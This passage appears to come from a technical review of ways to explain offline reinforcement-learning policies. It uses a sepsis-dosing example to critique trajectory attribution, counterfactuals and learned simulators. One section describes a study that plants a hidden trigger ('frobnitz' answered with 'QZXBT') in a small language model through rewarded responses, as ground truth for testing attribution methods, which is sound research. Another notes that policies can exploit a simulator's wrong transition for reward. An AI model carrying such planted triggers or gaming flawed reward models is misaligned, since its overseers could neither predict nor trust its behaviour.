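In their experiments, Deshmukh and colleagues then showed three trajectories from the selected cluster, chosen because they matched the current situation. They did not test what would happen if only those three were missing from the training data.

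### The grid world

Their simplest test was a grid in which a program has to reach a goal while avoiding walls and lava. It receives +1 for reaching a goal, −1 for falling into lava and −0.1 for any other step. The 60 training trajectories formed ten clusters, including these four:

| Cluster removed | Estimated initial value | States where the action changed | Change in the data set (W) | Decisions attributed to it |
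|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3061 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 0.2857 | 10.2% | 0.0111 | 37.5% |
| 4 | 0.2987 | 14.3% | 0.0042 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 0.3046 | 12.3% | 0.0005 | 50.0% |
| 9 | 0.3046 | 14.3% | 0.1745 | 0% |

Removing cluster 3, which contains journeys from the middle of the grid to a goal, lowers the initial value (the policy's estimated value at the start) by 0.0204, or about 7%. No other removal lowers it as much, so these trajectories seem to contain information that the rest of the data cannot replace.

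But the method attributes more decisions to cluster 6, whose removal lowers the value by only 0.5%. The two results are compatible because the attribution counts the decisions that change, while the value measures how much worse the policy becomes. If two routes to the goal are equally short, removing a cluster can make the program switch routes without lowering the value. Ties also favor cluster 6, because removing it changes the data set less than removing any other cluster. A doctor should therefore not assume that the records named most often matter most for survival.

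### Seaquest and the tie-breaking rule

Seaquest is a video game in which a submarine shoots at enemies and has to surface for oxygen. Deshmukh and colleagues cut 717 recorded trajectories into pieces of 30 steps, which formed eight clusters:

| Cluster removed | Estimated initial value | States where the action changed | Change in the data set (W) | Decisions attributed to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
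| None | 86.0 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 87.3 | 92.5% | 0.20 | 31.5% |
| 7 | 89.2 | 92.5% | 0.31 | 25.8% |
| 0 | 50.9 | 92.5% | 0.48 | 11.3% |
| 4 | 58.2 | 89.9% | 0.55 | 9.7% |
| 6 | 70.9 | 92.4% | 0.70 | 9.7% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 94.0% | 0.90 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 57.6 | 89.8% | 0.95 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 66.7 | 92.3% | 1.00 | 4.0% |

In Seaquest, two policies trained on less data have higher values than the original policy, 87.3 and 89.2 against 86.0. Three out of ten such policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, also have higher values than the original. These results contradict the paper's summary, which states that the original policy's value matches or exceeds the others in all three test environments. All of these values are offline estimates, so they do not establish which policy would perform best.

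The attributions are a bigger problem. Clusters 5 and 7 account for 57% of them, but removing either one raised the estimated value. Cluster 3 accounts for only 3%, yet removing it cut the value from 86 to 3. This may be because the retrained policies disagreed with the original almost as often as random policies would, whichever cluster was missing. Seaquest has 18 possible actions, so two policies that chose at random would disagree about 94% of the time. If the method only counts actions as the same or different, nearly every cluster ties in step 5 and the tie-breaking rule determines the attribution. The five clusters with the most attributions are also the five whose removal changed the data set least, in the same order apart from one tie. Most of the ranking could therefore have come from the data vectors, without reference to any decision.

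Deshmukh and colleagues also applied the method to a Seaquest policy trained with the algorithm of Fujimoto and colleagues. Clusters 5 and 7 again received the most attributions, which they took as a sign that the method gives consistent results across algorithms. But the distances between data sets do not depend on the algorithm, so the tie-breaking rule would favour the same clusters anyway. The reported shares of changed actions are also identical for the two algorithms, to four decimal places, in all eight clusters. Such a match is very unlikely, so it is probably a copying error.

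### What the reproduction confirmed

A reproducibility study with almost the same title, by Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tested four claims from the original paper and added Q*bert, another video game. It reached these verdicts:

| Claim | Grid world | Seaquest | HalfCheetah | Breakout | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing clusters lowers the estimated initial value | Confirmed | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
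| Clusters represent meaningful behaviour | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Distant trajectories influence decisions | Confirmed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| People can identify the attributed trajectories | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The team had the original code only for the grid world and wrote the rest themselves, without many of the original settings. They also trained for less time. Their Seaquest policy had an estimated value of 3.6 instead of 86, so the failures outside the grid world may come from differences in implementation.

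Some of the confirmations are weak too. In Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball against bricks, the original policy's value was 0.812 and the best of the others reached 0.811. The Breakout results also contradict the method's rule. Removing one cluster changed every action, yet all the attributions went to another cluster whose removal changed none. Either the code or the published table is probably wrong.

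To check whether clusters were meaningful, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many trajectories in each grid-world cluster showed a given pattern, such as falling into lava. In some clusters, more than 90% did. In Seaquest, they could clearly identify only one of the three behaviours in the original paper, refilling oxygen. They also found that all trajectories in a grid-world cluster had the same length, but this pattern disappeared when they used 250 trajectories instead of 60. In medical data, a cluster could similarly seem to group similar illnesses but mainly group hospital stays of similar length.

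The claim about distant trajectories is plausible, because learners pass values back, so a recorded route near the goal can affect a decision made far away. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this on a larger grid with 300 trajectories and found that most attributed trajectories were on average more than six steps from the state being explained. However, the method removes whole clusters, so if one nearby trajectory changes the decision, every distant trajectory in its cluster also counts as an explanation. The test therefore does not show that each distant trajectory had an effect.

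The reproduction concluded that the method does not yet generalise to many environments, and criticised its limit of one cluster per decision. In the hospital example, that limit would hide the 38 deaths.

### Two studies of human agreement

Deshmukh and colleagues also asked ten people who understood the grid world which trajectory best explained an action. The choices included two trajectories from the attributed cluster, one random trajectory and one from another cluster. Participants picked an attributed trajectory 70% of the time. When they could select several, an average of nine out of ten selected one of the attributed trajectories. However, they often considered the other attributed trajectory no more relevant than a random one.

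Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the study with 20 people, mostly from technical fields, and two grid positions. About 72.5% of the answers to the first question named an attributed trajectory. In about 63% of cases, participants identified all the attributed trajectories. The results were similar to the original study's, but the team considered both samples too small to support the claim.

Two of the four choices were attributed trajectories, so random guessing would pick one 50% of the time. If the 20 participants' 40 answers were independent, the 95% interval for 72.5% would be about 57% to 84%. Participants probably did better than chance, but each person answered twice and everyone saw the same two positions, so the real uncertainty is larger.

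The main problem is that the studies measured whether the trajectories seemed relevant to people, and more participants would not fix this. A route that passes through the right cell and then reaches the goal looks like a good explanation even if deleting it would change nothing. Deshmukh and colleagues took agreement as a sign that the method works, but they described the remaining 30% of answers as failures to identify what influenced the policy, and so as a sign that people need the method. That description assumes the attribution was correct, which a validation study would need to establish.

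Agreement shows that people can make sense of the selected trajectories, which is useful if doctors will review them. But agreement can be misleading when the advice is surprising, because doctors may find familiar cases convincing even if unfamiliar ones produced the recommendation.

### A controller that decides from recorded examples

Developers can build a policy that uses particular records to make each decision, rather than searching for the responsible records afterwards. *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Hüyük and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a policy, the Accountable Offline Controller.

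They first train a neural network to predict the return from the current observation, the history and a possible action. Its last layer turns the input into a vector b, and the predicted return is a linear function of b. So if a new case's vector lies on the line between the vectors of two recorded cases, its predicted return lies between theirs in the same proportion.

For each decision, the controller samples a set of possible actions, usually 100. For each action it finds a few recorded examples whose vectors surround the new one as closely as possible, and gives them weights w that are not negative and sum to 1. The estimated value of the action is

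$$\hat{v}(a) = \sum_c w_c v_c$$

where v_c is the return of example c. The controller also calculates a residual,

$$r = \left\| b - \sum_c w_c b_c \right\|$$

which shows how far the new case lies from anything it can build out of recorded ones. It discards actions with large residuals and takes the remaining action with the highest value.

Suppose the controller considers the low dose for a new severe patient and represents the case as a mix of two earlier patients who received that dose, with 70% weight on one who survived and 30% on one who died. The estimated chance of survival is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0, or 70%. The doctor can read both records and object if, for example, the survivor was 30 years younger than the new patient.

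Sun and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated pendulum whose dynamics varied. With 100,000 recorded steps, it scored −1.39 (closer to zero is better), compared with −1.5 for the best opaque method and −557 for copying the most similar record. They call this a low-data setting, but it has about 15 times as many steps as the data on which Gottesman and colleagues evaluated their intensive care policy.

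Filtering by residual was essential. With 300,000 steps, the controller scored −1.25 when it kept the half of the sampled actions with the smallest residuals, −503 when it kept 90%, and −853 when it kept all of them. However, the filter only compares actions with each other, so it still keeps half of them when a patient resembles nobody in the data. A doctor would need to see the residual itself, next to typical values for patients the data cover well.

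In a maze test, four programs each provided 250 trajectories, none of which went from the required start to the required goal. The controller reached the goal by combining routes, and the researchers could see whose trajectories it used at each step. It took one program's route more often when they added copies of that program's trajectories, and less often when they removed some. Seeing the behaviour change with the data is better evidence of where it came from than a plausible picture.

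The medical test used records of more than 6,000 patients on a general hospital ward. A version of the controller that imitates doctors was about as accurate as a neural network at predicting whether doctors would give oxygen therapy. The test measured only agreement with doctors, not benefit to patients.

The examples also do not account for everything that affects a decision. The network uses all the records to learn which patients count as similar, so a record can influence a decision without appearing in the list. In complicated tasks, v_c may be a learned Q-value instead of a recorded return, in which case the doctor sees a real patient with an estimated outcome. Even a recorded outcome reflects what that patient's doctors did afterwards, which may differ from what the policy would do.

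### Attribution to shorter segments of behaviour

A hospital stay can include a sudden crisis, a stable period and a slow recovery, so attributing one dose to the whole stay is imprecise. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) first divides trajectories into segments. A neural network assigns each step one of a limited number of codes, and a clustering algorithm groups these codes into behaviours by how often one follows another and how similar they are. The researchers then train a separate imitation model on each behaviour's segments. To explain an action, they find the behaviour whose model comes closest to predicting it.

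This avoids retraining the policy without each cluster, but it measures similarity rather than influence. In the hospital example, a model trained on low-dose cases would match the low-dose recommendation best. The method would miss the 38 deaths on the high dose because those patients received a different dose from the one recommended.

Rishav and colleagues tested the method on a grid world with lava, on HalfCheetah and on Seaquest. They found recognisable behaviours such as leaping forward and refilling oxygen, but labelled several clusters only as exploration or a transition stage. They also adjusted a clustering setting until people could interpret the results, so it is unsurprising that many clusters were interpretable. They report that the attributions were highly accurate but give examples instead of a figure, and they had no independent record of the correct attributions to check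 against.

The published formula for combining codes also seems to contain an error. It adds the squared distance between two codes to their similarity, so codes that are further apart count as more similar, which is the opposite of the stated aim.

### Attribution when a policy has several goals

Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, returned to deleting clusters and retraining, but measured the effect on each goal separately. Their policies balance two goals, such as speed and energy saving, according to weights chosen by the user. For goal i, the effect of removing a cluster is

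$$\Delta R^i = \frac{R^i_{\text{all data}} - R^i_{\text{without cluster}}}{R^i_{\text{all data}}}$$

A positive result means that performance on that goal fell. With equal weights on HalfCheetah, removing one cluster increased the return for speed from 1,781 to 2,387 and reduced the return for saving energy from 2,129 to 1,813. Videos showed that this cluster contained small, slow hops, which is consistent with these changes. The paper's discussion section says the opposite, that removing the cluster saved energy and reduced speed.

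The retrained policies also imitate the original imperfectly. On a simulated swimmer, with most of the weight on saving energy, the imitation trained on all the data travelled 36% further than the original policy. Removing a cluster changed the distance by at most 28%. Rajapakse and colleagues reported one value for each policy and did not delete random segments for comparison, so some of the effects may be due to chance.

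TREX has limited use for an offline policy because it needs a simulator to produce new rollouts of the trained policy, and it attributes behaviour to those rollouts rather than to the original records. But separate results for each goal would help doctors. If deleting a group of records left estimated survival unchanged but increased estimated kidney damage, doctors would know which trade-off those records affected.

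### Controls that an attribution test needs

These studies had no independent way to know which records caused a decision. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) addresses this with BehaviorTrace, a set of tests that uses a deliberately planted behaviour. Nautiyal trained a small language model to answer "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", both invented words. After a short warm-up on ten examples, the model learned by trial and error, and some early responses containing "QZXBT" received a bonus reward. Nautiyal therefore knew exactly which responses had reinforced the behaviour.

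In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, he removed the rewarded responses and trained the model again. The share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. When he instead removed an equal number of random responses, the share did not change. This comparison matters because deleting any responses and retraining might change a model's behaviour.

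He then tested methods that avoid retraining by comparing gradients. A gradient describes how a response would change the model's parameters. Responses whose gradients point towards the behaviour should be its causes. As a control, he ranked responses by the size of their gradients and ignored the behaviour altogether. Each method selected as many responses as there were true causes, and these shares were correct:

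| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the behaviour | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

The aimed methods no longer seem to work once they are compared with the control. Most of their success came from distinguishing training steps that changed the model from steps that did not. Every method was close to chance among the early steps that did change it. Each gradient covered a whole step, so all the responses in that step received the same score.

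Nautiyal also tested individual responses, and the results changed between runs. For one model, the main method scored 0.624, which seemed better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the same model generated new responses, the method scored 0.526, which did not seem better than guessing.

Not all of this applies to offline reinforcement learning. Nautiyal's model produced new training data as it learned. Offline records stay fixed, so the effect of deleting some of them is easier to interpret. The link between gradient size and the true cause also came partly from the training algorithm, which scales rewards within groups of responses. The evidence comes from one small language model with one invented word, in a preprint by a single researcher.

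The same controls apply here, and the earlier studies lacked most of them. Developers can retrain after deleting random groups of the same size, and retrain on the full data with different random seeds, to see how often the action changes anyway. They can check whether a ranking that ignores the decision gives the same answer, as the distances between data sets nearly did in Seaquest. They can also add a known cause to a test copy of the data, such as invented patients with odd admission numbers who all received a certain dose and survived. If the policy learns to give such patients that dose, a good attribution method should find the invented records.

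In the hospital example, deleting four random records of severe patients would reverse the recommendation only about once in 10,000 tries, so the recommendation depends on the four low-dose survivors in particular.

### What to ask about an attributed record

A doctor who receives a list of past patients as the explanation for a recommendation could ask the developers:

1. Did anyone retrain the policy without these records, or do they only resemble the current case?
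2. How often did the recommendation change after deleting equally many random records, or after retraining with another seed?
3. Did these patients receive the recommended treatment, and are the results recorded outcomes or estimates?
4. Which patients did badly on the same treatment, and which records made the alternative look worse?

For the low dose, the first three answers would be reassuring because the recommendation depends on four real patients who received the dose and survived. The fourth would add the patient who died on the low dose and the 38 who died on the high dose. The doctor would still have to check for confounding. If the four survivors were already recovering, the attribution would still be correct, but it would give the doctor a reason to reject the advice.

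## Asking what another action would have led to when there is no simulator

The records behind a recommendation show a doctor what happened to earlier patients, but not what would have happened to one of them on a different dose. A statement about how a given case would have turned out had something been different is called a counterfactual. Many explanation methods get counterfactuals from rollouts, which are sequences produced by running a policy in an environment or simulator. Rollouts are easy to produce in a video game, but without a simulator, rollouts of a sepsis policy would involve real patients.

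### Which explanations need rollouts

An explanation needs rollouts when it describes situations that the policy's own actions would bring about. People can read a decision tree without rollouts, because the tree gives an action for any state. Developers can also delete records and retrain a policy without rollouts. But VIPER needs an environment to run its unfinished trees in, and so do most methods that show how a policy behaves over time.

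HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir presented in 2018, condenses a trained program's behaviour into a short selection of important moments. Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, explain that it picks the states with the greatest potential effect on future rewards. They give the classic measure of a state's importance as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In the hospital example, the importance is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 for severe patients. If mild patients do equally well whatever they receive, their importance is 0. The summary would then start with severe patients, the ones for whom the policy gives surprising advice.

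With offline data, this measure has the same weakness as VIPER's sampling weights, because it depends on the estimated value of the worst action, which may never appear in the records. Conservative methods can make this worse by lowering the estimated values of rare actions. This widens the gap between the best and worst actions where data are scarce, so the summary may select those states instead of states where the decision matters.

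Clifford F and colleagues explain whole trajectories instead of single moments. To rank them, they multiply each state's importance by a measure of progress towards the goal, based on the state's estimated value relative to that of the final state, and average the result over the trajectory. From the highest-ranked trajectories, they take the one with the best outcome. At every state along it, they force a different action from the one the policy took, then let the policy continue. If the alternatives turn out worse, they treat this as the explanation for the original path.

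They tested this on Acrobot, in which a program swings up a two-part pendulum, and LunarLander, in which it lands a spacecraft. In LunarLander, the five trajectories that ranked highest on the new measure earned an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. The top five on the classic measure earned 117 and ran to the 1,000-step limit. Every alternative to the trajectory selected with the new measure earned less than that trajectory, while some alternatives to the trajectory selected with the classic measure earned more than it did.

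These results support the new ranking, but they are weaker evidence that the program's actions were right. The method scores each alternative action by what the same policy does afterwards. If a policy handles low blood pressure badly, any action that leads to low pressure will look like a mistake, even if a competent doctor could have managed the patient. In a hospital, picking the trajectory with the best outcome would also favour lucky patients, and the alternatives would look worse just because those patients were lucky. Clifford F and colleagues add that the method reveals less about a fully trained program, because that program's trajectories are all about equally good.

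Other methods change the whole policy instead of one action. Deshmukh, Srivatsan R and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, look for the smallest change that would raise or lower a policy's return to a chosen target. The changed policy π minimises

$$\left| J(\pi) - R_{\text{target}} \right| + k\, D(\pi_0, \pi)$$

J(π) is its average return, D measures how far its action probabilities differ from those of the original policy π₀, and k sets the weight of that difference. Setting a higher target shows what the policy would have to do better, and setting a lower one shows which changes would damage it. The distance term can stop the search before it reaches the target, so the method regularly replaces π₀ with the latest version of the policy. The method therefore reaches its final policy in small steps, and the total change may not be the smallest possible.

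Deshmukh and colleagues estimate J by running each changed policy in the environment, and tested the method on five simulated tasks. Developers without an environment could use an offline estimate of J, but any errors in that estimate would carry over to the explanation. In the hospital example, if a policy gives the low dose to a share x of severe patients, their estimated survival is 0.60 + 0.20x. The doctors give it to 5% of these patients, so estimated survival under their policy is 61%. Reaching 70% requires x to be 50%, so the explanation would be that half of the severe patients should receive the low dose. If true survival on the low dose were 38%, the lower end of its confidence interval, this change would reduce survival from 59% to 49%.

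*Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) explains a decision by finding a similar state in which the program would have acted differently. The program must plausibly have been able to reach that state, so the thesis's algorithms search over sequences of actions. One of them tries every possible action from a state, then does the same from each resulting state. Without a simulator, a search could only edit a patient's recorded measurements, and it might combine values that no course of treatment would produce.

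### Recorded trajectories show what the doctors did

Hospitals have thousands of recorded trajectories, but these show the behaviour policy, not the learned one. In the hospital example, a summary of typical severe cases would show the high dose, the opposite of what the learned policy recommends. The doctors' decisions also affected the states that followed, so once a doctor departs from the policy's advice, the rest of the record follows a different course of treatment from the one the policy would have chosen.

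A recorded stay tends to depart from the policy early. If doctors choose the policy's action half the time at each step, the stay follows the policy for an average of one step before the first disagreement. If they choose it 90% of the time, a ten-step stay follows the policy for about six steps on average.

Developers therefore need a substitute for rollouts. They can look for recorded cases that match the learned policy, learn a model of the environment from the data, or add assumptions about cause and effect through a structural causal model.

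### Recorded cases that match the policy

Showing only cases in which doctors did what the policy would have done has the advantage that everything shown really happened. But this approach assumes that there are enough such cases, and that the patients in them resemble the others whom the policy would treat the same way. If doctors had an unrecorded reason for their choice, the matching patients may have been healthier or sicker than the others from the start.

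A selection of matching cases can also leave out the advice that needs checking. Suppose the policy treats all 900 mild patients as the doctors did and gives every severe patient the low dose. Then 905 records match it, but only five of them (0.6%) involve severe patients, who make up 10% of the hospital's total. If a doctor reviews 20 matching records chosen at random, there is about a 90% chance that none involves a severe patient and the policy appears to do nothing unusual.

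Developers can correct the proportions with importance sampling weights, which count each low-dose record 20 times. Severe patients then make up 10% of the sample again, but the reviewer keeps seeing the same five people. This repetition is a sign that the method is failing. Other signs are matching cases much shorter than average, or a clear difference in initial health between matching and non-matching patients.

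When stays are long, hardly any record matches from start to finish, so developers may join matching steps from different patients. This requires the stronger assumption that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Developers can test this assumption by looking at information they left out of the state. For example, no single patient could follow a joined trajectory that passes from a 30-year-old with a broken leg to an 80-year-old with heart failure.

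### A model learned from the same records

A model of the environment learned from the records, often called a world model, can serve as a simulator. Developers can run the learned policy in it as often as they like, including along paths that no recorded patient followed. They have to assume that the state contains everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome, that doctors took the policy's actions often enough in similar states, and that small errors do not build up. If 5% of the model's predictions were seriously wrong, about half of all 14-step rollouts, the length used in the AI Clinician's data, would contain at least one bad step.

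A learned model can also repeat the error it is supposed to expose. Suppose again that all five low-dose patients in the hospital example were already recovering, and that the low dose would save only 40% of the 80 severe patients who were not. Its true survival rate among all severe patients would be (20 × 0.80 + 80 × 0.40)/100, or 48%. A model fitted to the records predicts 80%, because the five recovering patients are its only evidence, and the policy recommends the low dose for the same reason. If developers run the policy on 100,000 simulated severe patients, about 80,000 survive, which appears to confirm the policy. Simulating so many patients reduces random error but adds no information about the low dose.

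Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, deliberately produced this failure in the sepsis experiment mentioned earlier. Their simulated patients had four vital signs, including blood glucose, and 20% of the patients had diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate. A patient left hospital alive only if all four signs were normal and all treatment had stopped. The simulated doctors knew everything about the patients and treated them well, but departed from their usual policy at random in 5% of decisions. The researchers then removed glucose and diabetes from 1,000 recorded trajectories and learned both a model and a policy from the remaining variables.

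Dangerous glucose levels were fairly rare, so in the data without glucose, stopping treatment usually led to discharge if the other three signs were normal. The policy therefore stopped treatment in patients whose glucose was dangerously low, and the model predicted that they would soon go home. To guard against missing support, the researchers had assumed that any untried action led to death, and the policy never took an action without a precedent in the data. This did not prevent the error, which came from the missing glucose variable.

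Developers can find some errors in a learned model more easily by learning the policy from half of the records and the model from the other half. If the policy's advice depends on a few patients who survived by chance, the model's predictions will often contradict it. Developers can also compare predictions with recorded outcomes separately for uncommon actions. Neither test detects confounding if doctors had the same habits in both halves. A model learned from another hospital's records might detect it if doctors there chose treatments for different reasons.

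### Medical world models in 2026

Researchers are now building much larger models of this kind. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that simulate hospital records, scans, cells and surgical procedures. One system, MedDreamer, learns from hospital records how patients change over time, then trains a treatment policy on both real and simulated stays. Another, for acute kidney injury, combines several models and uses their uncertainty, along with a set of clinical rules, to discourage the policy from taking unsafe or unfamiliar actions.

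These systems can represent a patient in more detail than the 750 groups of the AI Clinician, but they still learn from what doctors chose to do. Liu and colleagues stress that predicting what follows a recorded treatment differs from simulating what would follow if someone imposed that treatment. A model may learn how doctors behaved towards certain patients instead of how those patients would respond. Hospital records also reflect access to care, coding practice and how closely staff monitored someone. A policy trained in a simulator with these biases can amplify them.

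The review suggests several ways to see whether a simulated future deserves attention:

- Does the prediction change sensibly when developers add clinical information that the model lacked?
- Does the stated uncertainty grow when information is missing, and as the rollout gets longer?
- Do rare but serious outcomes still appear?
- Do different treatments lead to clearly different futures?

A model of the severe patients in the hospital example could fail the first test once someone records which patients are recovering, because no data would then support its confident prediction for the others on the low dose. But this problem will show up only if somebody thinks of recovery and can find it in the notes. Liu and colleagues therefore also call for analyses of how much hidden treatment selection would change the result, and for tests on new patients. According to their review, simulators that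 plan, act and update themselves with each new observation come mainly from procedures such as guiding an ultrasound probe, where the effect of a movement is visible almost at once. The effect of a sepsis treatment may take days to appear, and the patient will have received other treatments by then.

### Simulators trained to resist exploitation

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a simulator is safe to optimise in. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a model that is 99% accurate but wrong about one crucial transition. A policy can learn to reach that transition repeatedly because the simulator gives it a reward it would never receive in reality.

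They therefore train the simulator against an opponent. If V_π(M) is the value of policy π in the real environment and V_π(M̂) its value in the simulator, the aim is

$$\min_{\hat{M}} \max_{\pi} \left| V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat{M}) \right|$$

The opponent looks for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real one, and the simulator learns to reduce that difference. Searching all policies directly would be too hard, but Dann and colleagues prove that the largest difference is at most a constant times the return of another reinforcement learning problem. In that problem, a program earns reward for reaching states where the simulator predicts badly. Developers can solve it with standard algorithms, collect real data in the states the program reaches, and retrain the simulator.

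In tests on five simulated control tasks, the original data contained few examples of difficult situations, such as a robot's foot hitting the ground. The new method reduced prediction errors in those situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. Average error fell in four of the tasks and rose in the fifth, a pendulum. The comparison is not quite fair, because the ordinary model learned only from the original data, while the new method also collected samples from the difficult situations. A second experiment gave both methods a million steps in the environment and then trained new policies only in the resulting simulators. The policies from the new simulators came close to the best possible performance in all four tasks, and those from the ordinary simulators failed in three.

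A hospital with a fixed set of records cannot collect the extra data. The method's guarantee also requires a number κ such that, for every state and action,

$$d_\pi(s,a) \le \kappa\, d_{\text{data}}(s,a)$$

where d_π is how often the policy would produce that combination and d_data is how often it occurs in the data. The permitted error grows in proportion to κ. A policy that gives all severe patients the low dose would do so for 10% of the hospital's patients, compared with 0.5% in the records, so κ is at least 20. If the model's survival predictions are off by only 0.1 percentage points on average across the 1,000 records, all of that error could lie in the five low-dose cases, where the predictions would then be off by 20 points. For a dose that nobody received, no value of κ is large enough and the guarantee is void.

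Dann and colleagues propose an offline version, which trains the simulator until a second network cannot distinguish its transitions from recorded ones, and then keeps the policy close to the data. They do not test it in their experiments, and they leave for future work the settings where developers cannot choose the data. The offline version would probably make the simulator match the records more closely, but if the records are confounded, even a perfect match would reproduce the confounding.

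### One patient who died on the high dose

The family of a severely ill patient who died on the high dose might ask whether she would have survived on the low dose. Parbhoo and colleagues distinguish this question from the usual one in off-policy evaluation, which is how new patients would do under a different policy. A rollout from a learned model starts a new patient in the same recorded state, so it ignores what this patient's death reveals about her.

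A structural causal model can use that information. It treats each outcome as a fixed function of its recorded causes and of random influences, such as unrecorded differences between patients. To answer the family, an analyst infers which random influences are likely given that she died, changes the dose, and recalculates the outcome with the same influences. The analyst has to assume which variables affect which and what form the function takes.

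The second assumption matters even with perfect data. Suppose there is no confounding, and the survival rates of 60% and 80% are exactly true for severe patients. Out of every 100 such patients, let b be the number who would survive on the high dose but die on the low dose. The other numbers follow:

- The high dose saves 60, so 60 − b would survive on either dose.
- The low dose saves 80, so 80 − (60 − b), or 20 + b, would survive only on the low dose.
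- The remaining 20 − b would die on both.

None of these numbers can be negative, so b lies between 0 and 20. The patient died on the high dose, which makes her one of the 40 who would survive only on the low dose or not at all. Her chance of surviving on the low dose is therefore

$$\frac{20 + b}{40}$$

which is 50% if b is 0 and 100% if b is 20. The table shows both ends of the range and one case between them:

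| Per 100 severe patients | b = 0 | b = 12 | b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive on either dose | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| Survive only on the high dose | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| Survive only on the low dose | 20 | 32 | 40 |
| Die on both | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Chance that this patient would have survived on the low dose | 50% | 80% | 100% |

An ordinary rollout gives the answer in the middle column, 80%, which is correct only if a patient's survival on one dose is independent of whether she would survive on the other. All three columns are consistent with the same survival rates. Even a perfect trial of the two doses would leave the range unchanged, because each patient receives only one of them. More information about individual patients might narrow it.

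The low dose saves 20 more patients in every column, so the columns are equivalent for choosing a policy. They differ in who is harmed. In the first column, switching to the low dose kills nobody who would otherwise have lived. In the last, it saves 40 people and kills 20 others.

With the real records, the answer is even less certain, because true survival on the low dose could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 96%. If survival on the high dose stays at 60%, the patient's chance of surviving on the low dose could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

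### Why the Gumbel-max model answers 50%

Oberst and Sontag proposed a structural causal model that gives a single answer. For each possible outcome j with probability p_j, it draws a random number g_j from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The outcome that occurs is the one with the largest value of

$$\log p_j + g_j$$

This reproduces the original probabilities exactly. To calculate a counterfactual, the analyst keeps the random numbers that fit the observed outcome and changes only the probabilities.

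For the patient who died, let D be the random number for death minus the one for survival. On the high dose, death has a probability of 0.40 and survival 0.60, so she dies if D is greater than log(0.60/0.40), or log 1.5. On the low dose, she would die if D were greater than log(0.80/0.20), or log 4. The difference between two independent Gumbel numbers exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + eˣ), which gives

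$$P(D > \log 1.5) = \frac{1}{2.5} = 0.40, \qquad P(D > \log 4) = \frac{1}{5} = 0.20$$

Everyone with D above log 4 also has D above log 1.5, so half of the 40% who die on the high dose would also die on the low dose. The patient's chance of surviving on the low dose is therefore 50%.

By the same comparison, a patient who survives on the high dose has D below log 1.5 and therefore below log 4, so she would also survive on the low dose. This means b is 0 in the model. Oberst and Sontag designed the model to have a property they call counterfactual stability. Under this property, an observed outcome can change to another only if the new action multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than it multiplies the observed outcome's. Switching from the high to the low dose multiplies the probability of survival by 1.33 and that of death by 0.5, so a patient who survived on the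 high dose cannot die on the low dose.

The property makes sense if the low dose is simply gentler, but it is doubtful if some patients need the high dose to keep their blood pressure up. No data can settle this, as Oberst and Sontag acknowledge, so the model could fit the records well even if the assumption is wrong. Doctors can still judge how many patients might depend on the high dose. If they think 5 in 100 do, b is 5 and the answer becomes 25/40, or about 63%. Reporting the whole range of 50% to 100%, with the doctors' estimate of b, would be more honest than reporting only the 50%.

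### When an approximate simulator is still useful

An inaccurate simulator can still help reviewers find the right patients to examine. In their sepsis experiment, Oberst and Sontag paired each recorded trajectory with five counterfactual ones under the new policy. Each counterfactual matched the record until the policy chose a different action, so the two were easy to compare. They picked out the 10% of patients who had died but most likely would have lived, according to the model.

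For one of these patients, all five counterfactuals ended in a quick discharge after treatment stopped, but the full record showed that the patient's glucose was dangerously low at the time. A doctor reading that record could see that stopping treatment was unsafe and that the model had no information about glucose. The average result would not have revealed this. Oberst and Sontag prove that counterfactual outcomes, averaged over the recorded trajectories, match the model's own estimate of the policy's value, which was too high in the experiment.

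The example shows how such a review could work, but the researchers themselves had hidden the glucose readings, and they did not ask doctors to find the problem. In a real hospital, the missing factor might not be in the chart either. The review is most likely to succeed when the reviewer can see information that the model did not use.

A policy learned from hospital records is better tested in a simulator built from other knowledge than in a model fitted to the same records, because the simulator is less likely to share the records' errors. Liu and colleagues mention a simulator of type 1 diabetes that encodes how the body regulates glucose. Such mechanistic models have their own errors, and no good one exists for sepsis.

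An approximate simulator can also help to reject a policy. A model learned from the same data tends to overestimate how well the policy performs, so if rollouts still show patients going for hours with very low blood pressure, developers should investigate before anyone considers a trial. Good results in the same model are much weaker evidence. They are most informative over a few steps, for actions that doctors often took in similar states, and when several models fitted in different ways give similar results. Doctors reviewing a simulated course of treatment should be able to see how many patients' records support each step and where the simulation goes beyond those records.

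## Controlling the cost and length of explanations as problems grow

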